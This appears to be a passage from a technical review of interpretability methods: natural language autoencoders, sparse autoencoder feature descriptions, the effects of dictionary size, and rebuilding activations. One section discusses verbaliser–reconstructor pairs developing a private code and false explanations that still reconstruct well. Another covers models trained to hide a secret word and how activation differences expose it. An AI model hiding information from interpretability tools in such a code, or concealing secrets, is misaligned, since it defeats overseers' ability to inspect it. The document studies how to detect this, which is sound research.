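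Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this distinction their main objection. Reconstruction tests whether a sentence contains enough information to recover the activation, and a sentence can do that while describing the activation wrongly. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. The objection is sound as a criticism of the score, but it does not show that the explanations are wrong, which is why the tests with known answers matter.

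### SAE directions in a verbaliser

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave SAE vectors from Gemma 3 27B to the published NLA verbaliser without modifying it. Some of the explanations seemed reasonable when Lin and Chanin compared them with the feature's strongest activating texts and its existing description. There was little reason to expect an NLA to describe a single SAE direction, because it learns from whole activations, each of which combines many features. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and reported no success rate.

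Lin and Chanin also tried to score existing descriptions with the NLA. In one method, they used the reconstructor to convert a feature's description into a vector, then measured the cosine between that vector and the feature's direction. The score was almost always very bad. They suspected a conceptual error, and the most likely one is that the reconstructor produces whole activations rather than single feature directions. If an activation were the sum of 64 equally strong features at right angles, even a perfect reconstruction would have a cosine of 1/√64 = 0.125 with any one of them. The component that all activations share would lower it further.

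So a low cosine in this test does not show that the description is bad. A fairer version might subtract the reconstruction of a neutral text, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted one explanation's vector from another's, and then measure whether the result is closer to the right feature than to others. Lin and Chanin do not report trying this.

Comparing two descriptions worked better. The verbaliser wrote its own explanation of the direction, and a text-embedding model measured how similar it was in meaning to the existing description. Using only the last paragraph of the explanation helped slightly, because this NLA happens to discuss the final token there. But a high score means only that the two descriptions agree, and agreement has the same weaknesses here as in the tests of SAEVerbalizer.

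In later experiments reported on a public forum, a verbaliser trained at layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B gave coherent explanations of SAE features from layer 40, though the experimenter judged them only by informal inspection. The experimenter then fitted a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 41 of Gemma and used it to translate the directions of 45 Qwen features. Qwen's own verbaliser described the original directions, and Gemma's described the translated ones.

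The experimenter measured how much closer in meaning the two explanations of one feature were than explanations of different features. The advantage was 0.16 on a cosine scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.21. It rose to 0.21 when the experimenter mixed each direction with an average Gemma activation, which made the direction resemble the verbaliser's normal input more closely.

The translation evidently preserved some of the meaning, but the test was easy. The 45 features came from clearly different subjects, such as war, music and cooking, so a vague explanation could still be closest to the right one. The translation also changed details, turning a feature for food and recipes into one about cooking mushrooms. The test didn't measure whether any of the 45 explanations could predict when its feature fires.

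De Schamphelaere and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They studied a different NLA and found that the verbaliser's raw text did barely better than chance in detection until an explainer rewrote it.

### Whether the text reflects the verbaliser's own knowledge

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add its own knowledge to what the activation contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in two earlier methods, neither of which is an NLA. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another model's processing without necessarily training that model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

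LIT with Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered an average of 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses, across six subjects. A copy of Llama that saw the original text but no activations also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that a method has revealed anything beyond what is in the input text.

Li and colleagues then invented people and trained the subject model on each person's country, favourite food and other attributes, which the verbaliser did not know. When the attributes fitted common associations with the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to 0% when both the names and attributes were fictional. In a reversed experiment, the verbaliser knew the fictional facts and the subject model did not. LIT still gave the fictional answer in 12–45%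 of cases, depending on the attribute, although some of these may have been lucky guesses.

It matters less that the verbaliser reports only the input when the goal is to describe what activates an SAE feature, because that description should be about the input. But the verbaliser may add plausible details that aren't needed to activate the feature. Given a direction for "perpetuate", it could add earthquakes or stereotypes just because they fit the word.

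Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the NLA, argue that it has no hint from which to guess a convenient answer because it receives no question. But they accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than the activation encodes. They also studied a model that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of biased reward models. Its NLA sometimes named the study, which appeared nowhere in the NLA's own training text. The name need not have come from the activation, because the NLA had started as a copy of that model and its weights already contained the knowledge.

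Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer stronger evidence. They studied models trained further to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's and gave the difference to the verbaliser. Its text revealed the secret word for most of the models. An NLA for the original model could not know which word each altered model was hiding, so the information must largely have come from the activations. This shows that a verbaliser can read information it did not already have from activations, but not that the rest of its text comes from them.

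### A code between verbaliser and reconstructor

Training can reward the two halves for developing a private code. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance rose.

Researchers checked the final NLAs for a hidden code by altering the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. It would have been larger if the NLAs had relied on a code that depended on exact words or their order. Summarising the explanations or removing contradictions caused large drops, but these changes also remove information, so the drops are not clear evidence of a code.

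Changes that preserve a description's meaning would not break a code made of false statements. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "a passage about bus timetables" whenever "stop" followed "won't", and the reconstructor learned what this meant. A French translation would preserve the false statement, so the reconstruction would remain accurate.

The Qwen2.5-7B replication tested whether an NLA can work with false statements. In a second run, the experimenters asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start and left the rest of the training unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the finished NLAs' explanations:

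| Warm start | Explained variance after the warm start | Final explained variance | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its claims were false. In the normal run, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training, while reconstruction improved. At least in this small model, explained variance did not indicate whether the claims were true.

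These results may not carry over to larger models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower explained variance (0.61), but 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Even when Claude wrote false summaries, it nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and that token strongly affects the activation. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. A few accurate words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, while the rest is filler. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use. Both explanations could be true, and the false claims need not look like a deliberate code in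 either case. Either could mislead a reader who takes every sentence at face value.

Joint training removes some kinds of useless text. When the experimenters added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start summary, it disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training does not create the same pressure to remove false claims that differ from one activation to the next.

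The reconstructor offers a weak check on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a single false one, but the trend was too noisy to judge individual claims. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. This second check cannot be used for feature descriptions because an SAE direction has no neighbouring tokens.

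Another check is to use a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbaliser. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes the co-trained reconstructor's score from that of an independent reconstructor, and also judges whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. If an explanation scored well only with its own reconstructor, a private code between the verbaliser and that reconstructor would be a likely reason. The independent reconstructor would have to learn from accurate descriptions, though, because one trained on the same verbaliser's output could pick up the same false associations.

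## How dictionary size and explained variance affect the tests

Every test so far has taken the SAE as given. Its dictionary size can change the results considerably because it affects how narrow and rare the features are. Explained variance matters much less, except when researchers use descriptions to rebuild whole activations.

### Two dictionaries for one layer

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained two BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, each on about a billion tokens:

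| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
| Features per input dimension | 25.6 | 409.6 |
| Active features per token (k) | 64 | 64 |
| Average firings per feature in a billion tokens | about 488,000 | about 30,500 |
| Explained variance on held-out text | 0.704 | 0.711 |

With 64 active features per token, a billion tokens produce 64 billion firings. Dividing that total by the number of features gives the averages in the table.

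Increasing the number of features sixteenfold reduced the unexplained variance only from 29.6% to 28.9%. A training mistake was partly responsible. Eight parallel workers read the same documents, so the larger SAE was trained on about 125 million different tokens, eight times each. A version retrained on a billion different tokens left 28.7% unexplained, still a small improvement over the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary had itself improved by more than that when trained on four times as much text.

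One possible reason is that each reconstruction still combines only about 64 directions, however many the SAE can choose from. The larger dictionary may also have needed longer training, because its average feature fired a sixteenth as many times during training and the learning rate was a quarter as high. It had no dead features, though, since every feature fired at least once in a scan of a billion tokens.

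### Success rates in the two dictionaries

Explained variance was almost the same for the two dictionaries, but the inverter's success rate was not. The table gives the share of features that it activated in each quartile of activation density:

| Quartile | Smaller, 1 text | Smaller, best of 8 | Larger, 1 text | Larger, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 50% | 62% | 3% | 18% |
| Second | 93% | 97% | 8% | 33% |
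| Third | 97% | 98% | 17% | 52% |
| Most common | 93% | 98% | 50% | 79% |

These results are for encoder directions. Decoder directions of the larger dictionary did slightly better in three of the four quartiles, with success rates of 24%, 33%, 58% and 84% for the best of eight texts. Even the most common features of the larger dictionary had a lower success rate than the average for the smaller one (89%).

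Training on other features of the larger dictionary evidently did not make up for whatever makes its features harder.

The two tests differ in several ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain:

- Each dictionary has its own quartiles, based on 10 million tokens for the smaller one and 16 million tokens of different text for the larger one.
- The larger dictionary's sample had a minimum firing count for most features, and 64 of the 512 came from a fixed set that the researchers used for quick checks.
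- The thresholds differ (1.5846 and 1.6828) and are not on a common scale.
- Nobody measured corpus peaks for the larger dictionary, so a success there could be a strong response or a barely sufficient one. The researchers did not test descriptions of its features either.
- Luck helps more with the smaller dictionary. If firings were spread evenly, eight unrelated texts of 34 tokens would activate its average feature about 12% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the larger dictionary.

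The gap of 43 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The larger dictionary's features may be narrower, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect, but they are also rarer.

### Rarity

Rarity might explain much of the gap. In the uniform sample of 1,998 features from the smaller dictionary, the inverter activated 42% of the rarest tenth, 74% of the next tenth, and between 91% and 98% of each remaining tenth. Nearly three-quarters of the misses were therefore in the rarest fifth of features.

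The features that the inverter missed in the smaller dictionary typically fired about once every 22,000 tokens. The average feature of the larger dictionary fires only once every 33,000 tokens, so many of its features are as rare as the missed ones. Comparing features with the same firing rate would show how much of the gap remains, but the published results don't allow this.

In the rarest quartile of the smaller dictionary, the successes were also weaker. The best of eight texts typically reached only 23% of the corpus peak, compared with 89–94% in the other quartiles. Generating 64 texts raised this to 37%.

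A feature that fires once every 22,000 tokens still fires about 450 times in 10 million tokens, which is plenty for writing a description. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that there are enough examples, but the inverter lacks a way to recover them from the direction. That seems right for the corpus but is less certain for the inverter's training. Such a feature would be active in only about 180 of the 4 million natural activations used for supervised training, each time alongside dozens of other features. The inverter also trained on millions of SAE directions, but those came from the other dictionary.

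Rare features are somewhat harder even for methods that don't have to read a feature's direction. The language model that wrote new texts from corpus passages activated 84.5% of the rarest features and 98–100% of the others. The inverter activated 62% of the same rarest features. Descriptions written from corpus passages lost less on the rarest features, with a detection score of 0.774 in the rarest quartile and 0.810 overall, but their score for the rarest features fell to 0.710 with a second set of test passages.

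A wider dictionary also needs a larger corpus. To collect the same number of activating passages for an average feature, researchers would need 16 times as much text for the larger Qwen dictionary as for the smaller one. Paulo and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma 2 9B. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 10% of the features in a dictionary of 16,000 fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000.

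### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is when several narrow features replace one broad feature, as often happens when a dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", while a larger one has a separate feature for each phrase.

Splitting makes both kinds of text inversion harder. The directions for "don't stop" and "won't stop" may be similar, so an inverter could write "please don't stop now" for the "won't stop" feature and get a fairly high cosine without activating it. This would fit the inverter's failed texts, which tend to be about something related. Descriptions must also become more precise, because "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is correct for the original feature but too broad for either of the new ones.

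Absorption is a less obvious problem, in which a general feature stops firing on some of the text it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that fails to fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead.

An example shows why training encourages this. Suppose all mathematical text adds (1, 0) to an activation, and algebra adds a further (0, 1). Geometry text then produces (1, 0), and algebra text produces (1, 1). If the decoder directions are (1, 0) for the mathematics feature and (0, 1) for the algebra feature, the SAE needs both features to reconstruct the algebra text. If the algebra feature's decoder direction is (1, 1) instead, that feature alone can reconstruct the text. The mathematics feature can then use the encoder direction (1, −1), which gives a response of 1 to geometry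 and 0 to algebra.

Both solutions give perfect reconstruction, but the second uses one fewer active feature. If the SAE is limited to 64 active features, it can use the freed slot to represent something else and explain more variance. Better reconstruction can therefore come from features that are harder to describe accurately.

An explainer will probably miss the gap. Its input passages cover geometry, calculus and statistics, and nothing in them shows that algebra is missing, so it writes "mathematics". This description would score almost perfectly in detection with random negatives. Detection would reveal the error only if the negatives included passages about algebra, and generation scoring would reveal it only if the writer happened to choose algebra.

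Matryoshka training is meant to prevent absorption by making parts of the dictionary reconstruct activations on their own. For example, training might minimize the combined error of reconstructing each activation from the first 2,000 features, from the first 8,000, and from all of them. If a mathematics feature among the first 2,000 did not fire on algebra text, the smallest reconstruction would have a large error on that text, because the algebra feature comes later in the dictionary. Training therefore pushes the general feature to keep firing on algebra. Absorption can still occur between features in the same group.

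Some evidence suggests that the Matryoshka design helps as dictionaries grow. *SAEBench* (2025) tests whether changing a few features can remove a misleading association from a classifier. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest among the designs compared, and their scores improved when the width rose from 16,000 to 65,000 features. Standard ReLU SAEs improved too, but from the lowest scores. The test measures how useful features are for editing, so it does not show that Matryoshka features are easier to describe. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs also missed most of the true features.

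### Wider dictionaries and sensitivity

Tian and colleagues measured each feature's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it activates on text similar to its known examples. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini generated ten new passages similar to 15 short activating ones, and the score is the share of the new passages that activate the feature. The prompt did not include a description of the feature, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

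Average sensitivity fell as dictionary width increased, both in a family of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 65,000 to 1 million features and across seven kinds of SAE. Most features in the largest dictionary still scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features there with very good description scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did, without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave real activating passages the same rating 83% of the time.

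However, the decline with width was measured on a selected set of features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when a passage was shortened. This removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million. They note that the filter may favour simpler features. It therefore probably removed more of the difficult features from the wider dictionaries, in which case the true decline would be steeper.

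The filter may also explain why sensitivity barely correlated with how often a feature fires (−0.06), although rarity strongly predicted when De Schamphelaere and colleagues' inverter failed. The inverter failed mainly on the rarest features, which this filter tends to exclude. The tasks also differed, because GPT-4.1-mini had examples to imitate and the inverter had only a direction.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) did examine rare features separately, in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. As the width rose from 3,072 to 12,288, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The number of active features per token also increased, so the decline can't be attributed to width alone. Rare features scored much higher after 200,000 training tokens (0.802 and 0.793 at the two widths) than after 10 million.

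### Wider dictionaries and description scores

Description scores, by contrast, tend to rise slightly with width. Paulo and colleagues compared two sizes of dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, using the same models to write and judge the descriptions. These are the median scores:

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

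The differences are small compared with the variation between features. For half the features in the larger dictionary, detection scores were between 0.63 and 0.85. Each test needed 100 activating passages per feature, so the tests could include few of the rarest features, and the larger dictionary has more of these. The dictionaries also differed in sparsity at many layers. At layer 32, for instance, an average token activated 34 features in the smaller dictionary and 51 in the larger.

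*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 active features per token tended to get lower detection scores than those with 32. The Gemma dictionaries are of a different type, but if the same holds for them, the larger dictionary's extra active features would have lowered its scores, and its advantage might be greater at equal sparsity.

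The choice of negative examples is a more serious problem. Paulo and colleagues used random ones, which rarely reveal that a description is too broad. Feature splitting makes overly broad descriptions more likely, so a test with random negatives passes more of them as the dictionary grows. Paulo and colleagues propose taking negatives from passages that activate features with similar decoder directions, which would be a good test of whether a description distinguishes "won't stop" from "don't stop".

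Other evidence on width is mixed. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared 15 JumpReLU SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Wider SAEs consistently scored higher for interpretability, but the benchmark computes its score from contrasts between texts, not by testing descriptions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studied the effects of changing a text's script, wording, language or meaning. On Gemma 3 27B, it found nearly the same pattern with 262,000 features as with 16,000. Meng and colleagues' agreement scores were mostly higher for the smaller of their two dictionaries.

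These results need not conflict. A narrow feature activates on passages that closely resemble each other, so they are easy to summarise and to tell apart from random text. But the feature may not activate on other passages that fit the summary equally well. It can therefore score well on detection with random negatives, which barely tests for such misses, and poorly on sensitivity, which measures them directly.

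### Rebuilding an activation from descriptions

Explained variance becomes directly relevant when descriptions replace the SAE's encoder. A judge reads the description of every feature and predicts its activation, and the decoder combines these predictions into a vector. If f̃ᵢ is the predicted activation of feature i and x̃ is the resulting vector, the total error is

x − x̃ = (x − x̂) + Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̃ᵢ) dᵢ

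The first term is the SAE's own reconstruction error, and the second comes from wrong predictions. With perfect predictions, the second term is zero and the explained variance equals the SAE's, which is 0.704 for the smaller Qwen dictionary. If the prediction errors amounted to another 20% of the variance and were unrelated to the SAE's errors, the explained variance would fall to 0.504.

In preliminary experiments on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI replaced the whole encoder of a 131,000-feature SAE with predictions from descriptions. This almost completely destroyed the model's performance, though the researchers gave no figures. They studied the parts of the task separately instead.

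The researchers first kept only some of the truly active features, with their correct values, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from the original ones. The strongest features mattered far more than the rest. Keeping the strongest 20% gave an error of the same order of magnitude as the full SAE, but when the researchers chose features at random, they needed most of the active features to reach that level.

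The next test was whether a judge could identify the active features from their descriptions. The judge saw a 32-token passage and a list of every active feature plus 1,000 random inactive ones, and had to say whether each feature was active on the last token.

| Judge and descriptions | Active features identified |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from the strongest passages | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from passages of all strengths | 42% |
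| The same, with each description's fuzzing score | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, descriptions from passages of all strengths | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training on the task, descriptions from the strongest passages | 28% |

Telling the judge how reliable each description was helped more than using a much larger judge. But even when a judge identified more than half the active features, missing some of the strongest could change the model's predictions drastically. This measurement understated the effect of the judge's errors, because it used the true activations of the features the judge identified correctly and ignored features it wrongly identified as active.

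False alarms are the larger obstacle. The judge correctly rejected about 90% of inactive features, but in a dictionary of 131,000 features, the remaining 10% amounts to about 13,000 false alarms, compared with around 50 active features. Raising the judge's threshold did not solve the problem. When the researchers kept only predictions with more than 99.9% confidence, they still expected about 170 features, and this selection contained a truly active one only about 1% of the time.

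Dictionary size has its clearest effect on how accurately a judge must reject inactive features. To keep false alarms from outnumbering the 64 active features, a judge would have to reject 99.95% of inactive features in the smaller Qwen dictionary and 99.997% in the larger one. The larger dictionary raises the ceiling on explained variance by less than 0.01 but cuts the permitted false-alarm rate by a factor of 16.

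A false alarm does less damage when the wrong feature is similar to the right one. Mistaking "won't stop" for "don't stop", for example, would add a direction close to the right one. To check for such errors, EleutherAI's researchers matched the predicted features to the active ones by the similarity of their decoder directions. The results did not suggest that the judge was mostly choosing features similar to the right ones.

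The judge also had difficulty predicting how strongly a feature was active. Given only active features, it rated the strength of each from 0 to 9, and its ratings had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the true values. Current models would probably do better than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, but they would have to improve on all three parts of the task.

An NLA also rebuilds the whole activation from words, but it doesn't use an SAE, so no dictionary limits its score. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used an NLA for comparison, and it explained about 0.75 of the variance at layer 42, more than either dictionary. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the NLA's training rescales all activations to the same length and its text came from a different corpus.

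### Why explained variance does not limit single-feature tests

Testing one feature uses only its encoder, not the SAE's reconstruction. Whether "won't stop" activates the feature depends on the residual vector, the encoder direction, the bias and the threshold. A description could therefore predict a feature's activations perfectly even if the SAE explains only 30% of the variance.

Halving the length of every decoder direction in the smaller Qwen dictionary after training would lower explained variance without changing the detection, fuzzing or generation scores of existing descriptions. Explained variance would fall from 0.704 to about 0.53, assuming the SAE's errors are unrelated to its reconstructions and the offset keeps the average correct. The scores would stay the same because every feature would still fire on exactly the same texts with the same strength.

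Explained variance limits what the tests cover. The smaller dictionary has no features for the 29.6% of variance it misses, so activating 89% of its features does not mean accounting for 89% of the model's activity. Explained variance can also be related to test results indirectly, because the training choices that change it, such as k or the amount of text, also change the features.

### An experiment to separate the factors

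To isolate the effect of width, researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer, with the same k and several random starts for each size. They would need to do this once with the same text for every dictionary, and once with text scaled to dictionary size, so that a dictionary with 16 times as many features trained on 16 times as much text and its average feature fired as many times. A difference that appeared only with the same text would suggest insufficient training.

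The test features should then have matching firing rates, measured on one shared corpus that also supplies the corpus peaks. The inverter should train only on natural activations, so that its training doesn't give any dictionary an advantage. If it activated equally rare features equally often across dictionaries, rarity would explain the gap between the two Qwen dictionaries. If features from wider dictionaries still did worse, the narrowness of those features would be the more likely cause. Detection tests could use passages that activate similar features as negatives, to check whether descriptions distinguish the features that splitting produces.

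To study the effect of explained variance, researchers could hold the width and k fixed and save the SAE at several points in training. They could then compare the scores of the same features across these points, using only features whose encoder directions and firing rates barely changed. If the argument about encoders is right, these scores should stay the same while explained variance rises.

Rebuilding whole activations needs a separate comparison. For each dictionary, researchers could run the subject model under four conditions: with the SAE's true activations, with predicted strengths for the truly active features, with true strengths for features that a judge selects from the entire dictionary, and with both the features and their strengths predicted. The first run would measure the SAE's own error, and the others would show how much damage comes from choosing the wrong features and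 how much from misjudging their strengths.
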